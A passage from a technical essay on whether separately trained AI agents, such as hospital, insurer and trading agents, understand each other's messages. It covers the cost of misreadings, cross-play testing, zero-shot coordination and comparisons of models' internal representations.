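per message on average, including the 98% of messages it reads correctly.

Detecting silent errors can save most of this cost. Suppose a check catches three-quarters of the misreadings, and a person can then resolve each one for $1,000. The remaining silent errors cost 0.5% × $200,000 = $1,000 per message, and the caught ones add $15. If the check also stops 3% of correct messages, at $1,000 each, that adds about $29. The total falls from $4,000 to about $1,044 per message, so the check is worth having even though most of the messages it stops are correct.

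Intermediaries raise the cost. If a warning passes through four handoffs and each preserves its meaning 95% of the time, the share that arrives intact is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

or about 81%. With a loss of $200,000 per misreading, a single handoff at 95% costs $10,000 per message on average, and four cost about $37,000. For 95% of warnings to survive all four handoffs, each handoff would have to be about 98.7% reliable.

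The 81% figure is based on assuming that errors are independent and that no later agent corrects an earlier one. An agent that can ask the original sender a question may do better. But assuming independence makes the average error rate look less dangerous than it is. The VA's drug-code error affected a whole class of prescriptions rather than a random few. Similarly, if the 2% of warnings that are misread are all the ones about spreading outbreaks, the trading agent will fail every time it most needs the link.

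### Insurers' and hospitals' agents

US hospitals and insurers already use AI on both sides of prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve certain treatments before it will pay for them. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, says that hospitals' tools draft the requests and appeals, while insurers' tools sort and help evaluate them. At a workshop the institute held with people from both industries, several reported "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiplied the number of messages per request. Each round of submission costs the insurer an estimated $40–50 and the hospital or clinic $20–30, so every avoidable round wastes $60–80.

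Part of the trouble is that each insurer defines "medical necessity" by its own guidelines and coverage rules, so the same request can be straightforward for one and contentious for another. New federal rules require many insurers to exchange these requests electronically by January 2027, but PHTI points out that the rules don't standardise what the insurers require.

Part of the problem is missing facts, which a list of requirements could help with. In a pilot by the pharmacy company Optum Rx and the Cleveland Clinic, software showed clinicians during the visit what the insurer would need. By the two organisations' own figures, denials caused by missing information fell by 68% and appeals by 88%. The institute thinks current projects of this kind are too narrow to scale up yet.

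The rest is probably a conflict of interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but fail to act together, from conflict, in which their goals differ. It warns that conflict, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI systems become more capable. Insurers and hospitals disagree about money. In a March 2026 Reuters report, Roy and S K quote the head of the insurer Centene complaining that emergency patients with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis", a diagnosis that triggers more treatment. Hospitals reply that their tools record care accurately and help them resist unjustified denials. A hospital's agent that understood the insurer's criteria perfectly could write requests that meet them more often, but this would not settle whether the treatment was necessary.

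So prior authorisation does have AI on both sides of a link between two fields, but it isn't a clean example of agents misreading each other. Companies are extending these links anyway. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, November 2026) reports tests of agents that operate record systems and insurers' websites. *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Pifer Parduhn, December 2026) describes an attempt by an insurer and a Louisiana hospital system to automate most of prior authorisation.

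### When to leave agents unconnected

Specialised codes save effort, and most messages never leave their own field. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital's agents exchange 10,000 internal messages a day and send one warning a month to outsiders. If making each internal message readable to a trading agent adds one cent, the hospital pays about $3,000 a month for one readable warning, which is more than it would cost to have a person write it. It makes more sense to let the hospital agents keep their code and translate only the messages that leave the hospital, provided that the code contains the information outsiders need.

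Weak links between systems can also keep errors from spreading. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that mistakes that are tolerable in one system may compound across a network. The VA's shared database carried wrong drug codes from a few new sites into safety checks elsewhere. It also gave false reassurance, because a pharmacist without an automatic check at least knows to ask what else the patient is taking. But disconnecting systems leaves staff to make the checks by hand, and when the VA told staff at the older sites to do this, VA OIG doubted that they could keep it up.

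When agents' interests conflict, harm may come from one agent understanding another's message correctly. For example, a rival hospital's purchasing agent that understands the shortage warning could buy the remaining antibiotics first.

A link is worth having if

$$(1-p)\,G > pL + C$$

where *p* is the share of messages that the receiver misreads, *G* is the average gain from a message read correctly, *L* is the loss from a misreading and *C* is the cost per message of running the link. The gain should be measured against what the receiver would have done without the message, which may already be quite good. With the 2% and $200,000 from before and a running cost of $100, *G* must exceed about $4,200. If only one warning in 20 changes what the trading agent does, that warning must be worth about $84,000 more than waiting for the public news.

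The rule uses averages, so it can't justify a link where a single misreading could kill a patient or bankrupt a fund. The designers of such a link should first limit what the receiver can do on its own. If a cap on automatic sales held the loss from each misreading to $10,000, a 2% misreading rate would cost an average of $200 per message instead of $4,000, although the cap would also reduce the gain from correct warnings.

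By this rule, the purchasing agent has the best case for a direct link because it shares the hospital's goal, needs only a few facts, and can usually correct an order within days. The insurance agent can probably manage with a periodic summary. The trading agent should generally rely on public health reports. A private warning is most valuable to it before the news is public, which is also when trading on that warning is most likely to be illegal.

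## Test whether agents trained apart understand each other

How often the receiver misreads messages helps determine whether a link between two agents is worth having. That rate depends on both agents, so an agent that communicates well with one partner may not do so with another. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of language models and pairs of people settled on consistent conventions over repeated rounds, but mixed pairs of a person and a model did not. Finding out whether a trading agent understands a hospital agent therefore requires testing those two together.

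### The cross-play matrix

Engineers can run such a test in four steps:

1. Choose situations in which the right action depends on something only the sender can see. Make every right action equally common, so that the receiver can't do well by always choosing the usual one.
2. Pair every sender with every receiver, within each field and across fields, and give all pairs the same situations.
3. Record how often each pair reaches the right action. A table of these success rates, with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver, is a cross-play matrix.
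4. Repeat the test with the messages shuffled, so that each one describes some other situation. The success rate that remains is what guessing achieves.

Shuffling messages works better than comparing the agents with a second set that trained without messages. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a message channel gives networks extra capacity, which may help them learn even if they never communicate through it. Their survey also distinguishes positive signalling, where messages carry information about what the sender saw, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does, and communication requires both.

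Here is an invented result for a hospital group and a trading group, each with one sender and one receiver. Outbreaks fall into four equally common categories that require different actions, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Each sender-receiver pair plays 200 trials.

| Sender | Hospital receiver | Trading receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 90% | 45% |
| Trading | 70% | 88% |

A different 200 trials would give slightly different rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, as

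$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{200}}\approx 0.021$$

where *s* is the success rate and *n* the number of trials. The 90% rate therefore has a standard error of about two points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 86% to 94%. For the hospital sender with the trading receiver, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval runs from 38% to 52%. This pair does clearly better than chance and clearly worse than either home pair.

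Judging by the home pairs, the low score of 45% most likely comes from a mismatch between the hospital sender and the trading receiver. The hospital sender's messages must contain the necessary information, since the hospital receiver usually acts on them correctly. The trading receiver must be capable of the task, since it succeeds with its own sender.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the usual way to summarise a matrix. If *J*(*a*, *b*) is the success rate when group *a* sends and group *b* receives, the cross-play score is

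$$XP(a,b)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(a,b)+J(b,a)\big)=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.45+0.70)=0.575$$

The home pairs average 89%, so the gap is 31.5 points. Averaging the two directions suits games in which agents swap roles, but if a hospital only sends warnings to traders, the 45% for that direction is the relevant figure. A small gap doesn't prove that agents understand each other. Two groups that succeed 30% of the time both at home and with each other have no gap but hardly communicate. Wolski and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding agents that do badly at home.

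Because the test makes every category equally common, its overall success rate won't match the rate in use. Suppose a receiver acts correctly on 98% of "no outbreak" messages but only 60% of "spreading" ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, it scores 79%. If one real message in 100 reports a spreading outbreak, the receiver will be right about 97.6% of the time but still mishandle 40% of the "spreading" messages. A useful test report gives the rate for each category. Rare categories may need extra trials, since with 50 trials the 60% rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

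The formula also assumes that trials are independent. If the 200 trials consist of ten messages about each of 20 outbreaks, a receiver that misreads one message about an outbreak will probably misread others about it. In the worst case, the test has only 20 independent observations, and the standard error of the 90% rate rises from 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. Accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test that Miller analysed.

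### Zero-shot coordination

Testing with strangers became standard through research on zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must work together without having practised together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating. If they choose the same one, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn the full point every time. Agents from separate training runs can't know which of the nine the other has settled on, so they match about one time in nine. They would do much better to choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

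Hu and colleagues then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. Agents trained with one standard method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one failing pair, an agent used a certain colour hint to indicate discarding the first card, but its partner took it to mean playing the second.

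The 2.52 depends on how the agents were trained as well as on the game. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports almost perfect cross-play in Hanabi from a standard training method, mainly by rewarding agents more strongly for keeping their choices random during training. In another game, Yokai, agents trained with enough randomness to make all the runs agree played extremely poorly.

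Most of this research trains one program several times from different random starting points and compares the runs, which takes less work than having several teams write their own programs. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this shortcut is reasonable. They made 11 working versions of a program by varying technical details and trained each version eight times. The average score in Yokai was 4.89 when they paired runs of the same version and 4.85 when they paired runs of different versions, which supports the shortcut. But every version used the same training method on the same game. A hospital agent and a trading agent differ in their data and goals, and the study didn't test those differences.

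Another reason for caution is that good scores between nearly identical agents from separate training runs can greatly overstate how well an agent will do with a very different partner. Hu and colleagues tested Hanabi agents with people. They chose a conventionally trained agent that scored 20.99 with agents from other runs, close to its score with its own partner. It averaged 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club, while an agent trained with the paper's new method averaged 15.75 with the same people.

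The number of agents matters as well as the number of trials. If eight agents all play each other in both roles, there are 56 pairings, and one bad agent appears in 14 of them. When Hu and colleagues left out the worst of 12 agents, one method's average rose from 15.32 to 18.28. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each training run in only one pairing per version when they estimate the error. A single successful pairing may also be luck, since two arbitrary codes sometimes happen to match. The success is real for those two agents, but retraining either one could undo it.

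Zero-shot coordination allows no learning during the test. Ad hoc teamwork, an older line of research, lets a newcomer learn about its partners while working with them. A link is worth testing both at first contact and after some practice, because a pair that starts badly may need only a few corrected examples.

### Successful misunderstandings

With many agents, a matrix can show who is compatible with whom. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses one to sort agents into conventions, and an adaptable agent can belong to several. It defines compatibility by score alone, which is reasonable if only the score matters, but two agents can score perfectly while interpreting their signals differently.

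Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Successful Misunderstandings* with a variant of Lewis's game that has two states and two actions. The players are in separate environments, and one round goes as follows:

1. The sender sees that the state is red or green, and sends a signal.
2. The receiver sees only the signal, and opens or closes a switch.
3. Both agents get +1 if the action fits the state and −1 if it doesn't. The sender never sees the action, the receiver never sees the state, and neither knows in advance which action fits which state.
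4. The sender adds the reward to its score for using that signal in that state. The receiver adds it to its score for responding to that signal with that action.

Agents take both roles, and they favour signals and actions with high scores. A sender that has no suitable signal for a state invents one. The agents also make some random choices, but these fade out over the first 5,000 rounds.

An agent keeps separate scores for sending and receiving, so nothing forces it to interpret a signal as it would use it. Suppose that red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. Two agents could end up with these habits:

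| | Sends for red | Sends for green | On receiving X | On receiving Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | X | Y | Closes | Opens |
| Agent 2 | Y | X | Opens | Closes |

The agents succeed every time. When Agent 1 sends X for red, Agent 2 opens the switch, and when Agent 2 sends Y for red, Agent 1 does the same. But Agent 1 would close the switch if it received X itself. If it assumes that Agent 2 interprets signals the same way, it will wrongly conclude that red calls for closing the switch.

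To detect this, Kondylidis and colleagues measure how often the "intent" is met, meaning that the sender would have chosen the same action as the receiver if it had received the signal itself. For the two agents above, the figure is zero. A successful misunderstanding is a round that earns the reward without meeting the intent.

A newcomer that joins the two agents receives X for red from Agent 1 and X for green from Agent 2, so no single response to X can be right for both. It has the same problem as a sender, because the two agents respond to X in opposite ways. Unless the agents add new signals or the first two change how they use the existing ones, the newcomer can succeed only half the time.

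The experiments had two phases of 10,000 rounds each. The agents developed their signals in the first phase and met a new partner in the second. Kondylidis and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. The table gives averages at the end of each phase, with rewards as a share of the maximum.

| First phase | Reward | Intent met | Second phase | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 100% | 49% | A third agent joins | 80% |
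| Three agents, all meeting | 99% | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 99% |
| Three agents, two never meeting | 99% | 50% | The two start to meet | 71% |

The 49% for pairs averages two very different outcomes. In about 40% of runs the intent was nearly always met, and in another 40% almost never. The successful runs recovered after the third agent joined. The others mostly didn't, even though all three agents could keep learning for another 10,000 rounds.

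Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretation requires at least three agents, and that every agent must be able to meet every other. If Agent 1 succeeds with both Agent 2 and Agent 3, those two must respond to its signals in the same way. When all three meet, this holds for every pair of receivers, so all three must respond to signals in the same way and send signals that match. If Agents 2 and 3 never meet, Agent 1 can send messages in one code and receive them in an unrelated one. In a larger population, only three agents need to succeed with each other in every situation. Any other agent that succeeds with one of the three, as both sender and receiver, must share their code.

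The paper reports that the conditions also held with three states and three actions, and with unequal rewards. It is less clear how far they apply beyond such small games. In one version of the experiments by Toquebiau and colleagues, populations of ten neural networks met both conditions but did not learn to imitate each other. They succeeded in about 98% or more of games on all four sets of images, but two agents looking at the same scene chose the same symbol only 54–76% of the time. The agents may still have understood each other, since agents with 100 symbols can use synonyms that everyone understands, as people do with "sofa" and "couch". But synonyms make a language slower for outsiders to learn. In populations of 100 that named colours, a new listener needed about 10,000 interactions to reach 95% success, compared with fewer than 5,000 in populations trained to imitate strongly.

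A language model reads and writes with the same network, so a complete reversal like that of X and Y seems unlikely. A partial one is easier to imagine. Suppose a hospital agent calls a pneumonia "severe" when many patients may die, while a trading agent takes "severe" to mean contagious enough to ground flights. As long as the deadly pneumonias are also that contagious, selling airline shares is the right response and the misunderstanding goes unnoticed. Legionnaires' disease would reveal it, because the hospital agent would call it severe, but people catch it from contaminated water and hardly ever from each other. The test situations should include cases like this, where two plausible readings of a message lead to different actions.

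### Testing language-model agents

The test needs some changes for language models because they already share a vocabulary and keep the conversation in context. Both can make two agents seem to understand each other better than they do.

Swapping partners is still the first test to run. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) paired Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every combination, alternating which agent spoke first. In each round, two agents with private projects exchanged up to five messages each, then bought resources from a common pool. If they asked for more of any resource than the pool contained, both got nothing. When their goals conflicted most, pairs reached 63% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18% when they couldn't talk.

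Mixed pairs did not generally do worse than pairs of the same model. In the games with most conflict, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini reached 80% together, compared with 64% and 68% when each played with a copy of itself. In the games with least conflict, GPT-5 mini and Qwen reached 87% together, between the 94% and 76% they scored with copies of themselves. A score in between suggests that the weaker partner is lowering the pair's result. Mismatched language is a more likely explanation when a mixed pair scores below what either agent achieves with a partner like itself, as in the hospital and trading matrix. These were general-purpose models, so the experiment provides little evidence about specialised ones, but it is evidence against the idea that models from different companies routinely fail to understand each other.

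The next step is to remove the conversation history. Yao and colleagues erased one agent's memory after each round. GPT-5 mini then found the best joint plan about six percentage points less often and Qwen about eight, while Sonnet did slightly better. A drop suggests that the pair was relying on something it had worked out together, which a replacement agent wouldn't know. Losing the history can also help agents move on from a mediocre plan. When Qwen pairs with fully compatible goals had settled on one, they repeated it 61% of the time with the history and 21% without it.

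Researchers can also remove shared history from existing logs by pairing rounds from different conversations. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other. The agents found the right shape in 95% of rounds, and about 98% of their messages contained wording that both partners used. When Wang and colleagues made artificial pairs from separate conversations about the same shape, the overlap was again 98%, so it came from the model's existing vocabulary and its long descriptions. Among people, the overlap nearly vanished in artificial pairs. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence that two agents have worked out a meaning together. The method needs no new conversations, but artificial pairs never play the game, so it can't show whether they would have succeeded.

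A restatement captures meaning better than word overlap does and can serve as a version of the "intent met" measure. The tester asks the hospital agent and the trading agent the same questions about the warning, such as whether patients can infect each other and what would make the warning out of date. Questions that the message doesn't answer word for word work best, because a model can repeat "severe pneumonia" without interpreting it. It is safer to question the trading agent after it has acted, or to question a copy of it, because the questions might alert it to a mistake it would otherwise have made.

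Even a correct restatement doesn't guarantee the right action. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, agents asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds, often after agreeing on a plan that would have worked. A language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 42% of those rounds, although its judgements matched people's only moderately well. For one pairing, Yao and colleagues also showed both agents each other's projects from the start. The agents then misjudged each other's plans or needs in 1% of rounds, down from 37.5%, but abandoned agreements almost as often as before (13.8%, down from 14.8%).

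The tester should therefore score the order the trading agent places, not its description of what it will do. If the agent answers the questions correctly and then places the wrong order, a better shared vocabulary won't help, but checking each order against the agreed plan before it goes through might help.

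## Compare what specialised models represent internally

A cross-play test can show that a trading agent misreads a hospital agent's warnings, but not whether the trading model lacks a distinction that the warnings depend on. To find out, researchers give both models the same inputs, record their internal representations, and measure how similar these are. If training on one field's data makes a model incompatible with models from other fields, as the conjecture predicts, the representations should differ.

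The usual measures for comparing models' internal representations look at relations between inputs, such as which outbreaks each model places close together. Comparing the models' internal numbers one by one doesn't work, because one model may use 2,000 numbers per input and another 4,000, and even models of the same size can store the same information in different places.

### Two measures of similarity

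Nearest-neighbour overlap measures how often two models place the same inputs near each other. For each of *n* inputs, one finds the *k* closest other inputs in model A's representation and the *k* closest in model B's, and counts how many appear in both lists:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Here *N*<sub>k</sub><sup>A</sup>(*i*) is the set of input *i*'s neighbours in model A. The overlap is 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the overlap averages *k*/(*n* − 1) for unrelated models.

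Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement of inputs, including the distances between inputs that are far apart. Let *X* be a table of model A's representations, with one row per input, and *Y* the same for model B. After subtracting the average from each column, the common linear version of CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

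where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and it stays the same if one model's representation is rotated or uniformly enlarged.

In this invented example, each model represents an outbreak by a single number.

| Outbreak | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model | 1 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
| Trading model | 11 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 22 |

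With *k* = 1, the overlap is 1, because both models put P next to Q, R next to S, and T next to U. Unrelated models would average 0.2. With one number per outbreak, CKA is simply the squared correlation. After subtracting the average of 11.5 from each row, it comes to

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2\;\sum_i y_i^2}=\frac{201.5^2}{401.5\times 401.5}\approx 0.25$$

The score is low because the two models put the pairs in a different order. CKA can also be high even when no outbreak keeps its nearest neighbour. For example, it is 0.999 if the hospital model places the six outbreaks at 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103, and the trading model places them at 0, 3, 1, 100, 103 and 101.

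Overlap doesn't measure how far apart things are, and when a few large differences dominate the CKA score, it can miss fine distinctions that an outbreak warning may well depend on. Both measures also depend on the choice of inputs. If none of the test outbreaks spreads before symptoms appear, neither score can show whether the models represent that possibility.

### Stitching

Stitching directly tests whether one model could use the other's representations, which neither measure shows. Engineers cut two trained networks at a chosen depth and connect the front of one to the back of the other through a small adapter. They train only the adapter, then measure how well the combined network does its task.

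Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, stitched together parts of different world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. They used three models, each with six prediction layers and image features from a different vision system (DINOv2, SigLIP or MAE). They joined the first three layers of one model to the last three of another and used the combined model to plan movements in two simulated environments, PointMaze and Wall.

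| Front layers | Back layers | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

All the combinations worked fairly well in PointMaze. In Wall, the MAE model was usable as the back half but almost useless as the front half. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the MAE model's weaker planning in Wall, since an adapter can convert features but can't supply information that the front layers never extracted. This explanation is incomplete, because the MAE model alone succeeded in more than half its attempts there. Small mismatches probably also grew during planning, which feeds each prediction back into the model to make the next one.

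A failed stitch may only mean that the engineers joined the models at the wrong layer. When Li and colleagues joined DINOv2 to SigLIP after the first layer, the success rate in Wall was 30%, compared with 62% after the third. A successful stitch can also mislead if the adapter is large enough to learn much of the task itself.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its critics

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as photographs and text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) lists the three causes that Huh and colleagues suggested: varied tasks require a model to capture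 more of reality, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. If the hypothesis holds for specialised models, hospital and trading models should become more compatible as they improve, which is roughly the opposite of the conjecture.

Some of the evidence came from giving images to vision models and their captions to language models. The more capable the language model, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models.

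Gröger and colleagues found two flaws in such comparisons. When there are few inputs, CKA rises with the models' width (how many numbers they use per input), even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep models because more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for both flaws, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image, and counted only the similarity that exceeded about 95% of the shuffled scores. Shuffling messages in a cross-play test works on the same principle.

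Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the steady rise with model size disappeared. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They see this as refining the Platonic version, since two models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours.

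*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA similarity was 0.612 between trained models, compared with 0.864 between untrained models with random weights. So training had made the models less alike, and much of their similarity came from their shared architecture.

These scores aren't corrected for width, which might account for part of the 0.864. But nearest-neighbour overlap, which width hardly affects, was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. The result doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who compared more and less capable trained models. It does show that a high score alone is weak evidence that two models can communicate, since untrained models can score high even though they can't communicate anything.

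Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, which suggests that the models process a problem similarly at first but compute their answers differently. In the middle layers, representations were more similar on problems where two models gave different answers (average CKA 0.951) than on problems where they gave the same one (0.906).

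*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how models that share no data can become similar. Doshi and colleagues generated artificial languages in which a tree of rules produces each sentence. Two languages shared the upper rules, which stand for abstract meaning, but had different lower rules and different words. They trained a separate small language model on each language. When the two models processed translations of the same sentence, their neighbourhoods were most similar in the middle layers, and the similarity grew with the number of rules the languages shared.

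However, models with similar neighbourhoods didn't necessarily store shared meaning in the same place. Doshi and colleagues call this stronger property alignment, and tested for it within a single model trained on both languages. They trained a simple classifier to read a shared feature of meaning from sentences in one language, then applied it unchanged to the other. This worked only if the model's training data included enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Halving the share of mixed sentences doubled the amount of data the model needed, and without any, more data barely helped.

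By analogy with the artificial languages, a model might need texts that discuss outbreaks and markets together before it represents both in the same terms. This may be too optimistic, because every sentence in the artificial languages had an exact translation, so both languages could express the same things. Medicine and finance may differ in their higher-level rules as well as in their words.

### Specialised scientific models

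The broadest evidence on specialisation comes from models of matter. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) covers 59 models, most of them trained on materials, molecules or proteins. It compares how they represent the same structures in the last layer before the output.

Many of the models were fairly similar. Among models that predict the energy of a material, those with smaller errors were more similar to the best one. General language models resembled specialised chemistry models when both received molecules written as strings of text. These results support the Platonic hypothesis. The flaws that Gröger and colleagues identified should matter little here, because Edamadaka and colleagues used a single layer per model and mostly tens of thousands of inputs.

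The causes of similarity between models depended on whether they had trained on the kind of input being tested. For familiar inputs, Edamadaka and colleagues used OMat24, a collection of materials on which most of the models that take three-dimensional structures had trained. On these inputs, training data affected similarity more than architecture did. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to an EqV2 model, which has a different architecture but was also trained on OMat24, than to another eSEN model trained on a different collection. The weaker models had little in common with one another.

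For unfamiliar inputs, they used large molecules from a collection called OMol25. Now models with the same architecture resembled each other most, whatever they had trained on. Nearly all of them performed poorly and represented the molecules in much the same way, leaving out information needed to tell complex structures apart. Global similarity was higher than on the familiar materials, while neighbourhood similarity was lower. So a high global score on unfamiliar inputs may mean only that two models are missing the same information. Usama and Chang found something similar in language models, whose average CKA was 0.897 on the problems that most models failed and 0.830 on those that most solved. (In mathematics it was the other way round.)

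An outbreak report is familiar to a hospital model but probably unfamiliar to a model trained only on prices. The closest parallel in the study is between two versions of an architecture called MACE, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials. Their representations differed considerably even though their designs were nearly identical. The molecule version predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented the molecules differently from the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it had found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, since one of those other models did much better on a more varied test.

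This is fairly good evidence for the first half of the conjecture, that training on a narrow field can produce an unusual representation even when the predictions are good. None of these models exchanged messages, so the study does not show whether the unusual representation would have made a model hard to understand.

Some evidence from astronomy points the other way. Borrell and colleagues compared 11 families of models on images of galaxies. AstroPT was the only image model trained mainly on galaxies; the rest had learned from everyday images, video or text. The researchers tested how well a simple linear formula could recover three physical properties of a galaxy, including its mass in stars, from each model's representation. Models that did better on this test tended to have more neighbours in common with the other models (the correlation was about 0.45), but CKA showed no clear relationship.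 They left one family, DINOv3, which followed a different pattern, out of this comparison.

AstroPT was no better than the other models at recovering the physical properties, and its similarity to them was not unusual. Borrell and colleagues conclude that size and varied data can substitute for specialised training, at least for galaxy images.

They also compared the image models with Specformer, a model trained only on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Image models that recovered more physics had more neighbours in common with Specformer, even though a galaxy's spectrum and image look nothing alike. This gives some hope that a hospital's model and a trading desk's model might represent the same outbreak similarly, though one observes patients and the other prices. But a galaxy's mass directly affects both its image and its spectrum, whereas prices reflect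 an outbreak only through what investors expect and do.

### General and medical language models

Many specialised agents are general language models with some extra training, so they start with far more in common than the scientific models did. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, with Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version with further training on medical text. They gave both models two tests based on terms from health records. In the definition test, the models had to choose the right meaning of a term from five options. In the identification test, the models had to decide whether a word was jargon in its context.

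| Test | Questions | Guessing | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Identification | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The medical model did worse on both tests, though the gap on definitions is small enough to be chance. In the identification test, the two models made opposite mistakes. Of the 368 questions that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary words that it took for jargon, such as "tablet" and "addiction". Of the 197 that only the general model got wrong, 196 were jargon that it missed, including some everyday words that have a special clinical meaning.

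The general model's mistake is probably more harmful in communication with outsiders. If an agent explains only the terms it classifies as jargon, the medical model will explain too much, but the general model may leave a word like "positive" unexplained, and a trader will read it as good news.

Keng and Sun then looked for the parts of each model that produced the answers. A language model consists of many components, mainly attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks that process each word's representation. Each component adds to or subtracts from the scores of the possible answers, so researchers can calculate how accurate the model would be if that component alone decided. Keng and Sun ranked the components of both models by this accuracy and compared the rankings using a correlation that gives the most weight to the top ranks. The correlation was 0.72 for definitions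 and 0.59 for identification, where 1 would be an identical order. On definitions, the same four components ranked highest in both models. Disabling the 20 best components in either model reduced its accuracy on definitions to the level of guessing.

The medical training thus seems to have changed how strongly existing components influenced the answer, without moving the knowledge. Consistent with this, adjusting only the strength of each component raised the medical model's identification score from 53.1% to 56.1%, mostly because the model mislabelled fewer ordinary words as jargon. The method measures only each component's direct effect on the answer, so it could miss a reorganisation that works through other components.

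Keng and Sun also tested whether the components that recognise medical jargon also recognise materials science jargon. The general model scored 73.9% on an identification test based on abstracts of materials papers. Nine components ranked among the 50 best for both medical and materials jargon, but not for ordinary reading comprehension. Two of these nine were almost as accurate on the materials test as the whole model. So part of the ability to recognise specialist language may not be specific to one field. The medical model wasn't given the materials test, so these results don't compare models specialised in different fields.

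The study supports the idea that a little extra training preserves most of what two models represent in common. But it compares only one pair of small models, and the medical training differed from the general training in more than its subject. Keng and Sun tried to train a better-controlled version but did not get reliable results. A model with much more specialised training could differ far more from a general one.

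Even models with a common origin are likely to represent rare terms differently. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that language models and text-embedding models represent frequent English words more similarly than infrequent ones. The error seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, just as the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. If so, a word that is 100 times rarer has about ten times the error. They tested common English words, but a medical term that rarely appears in financial text should have the same problem in a model trained mainly on finance.

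### When a translation must exist

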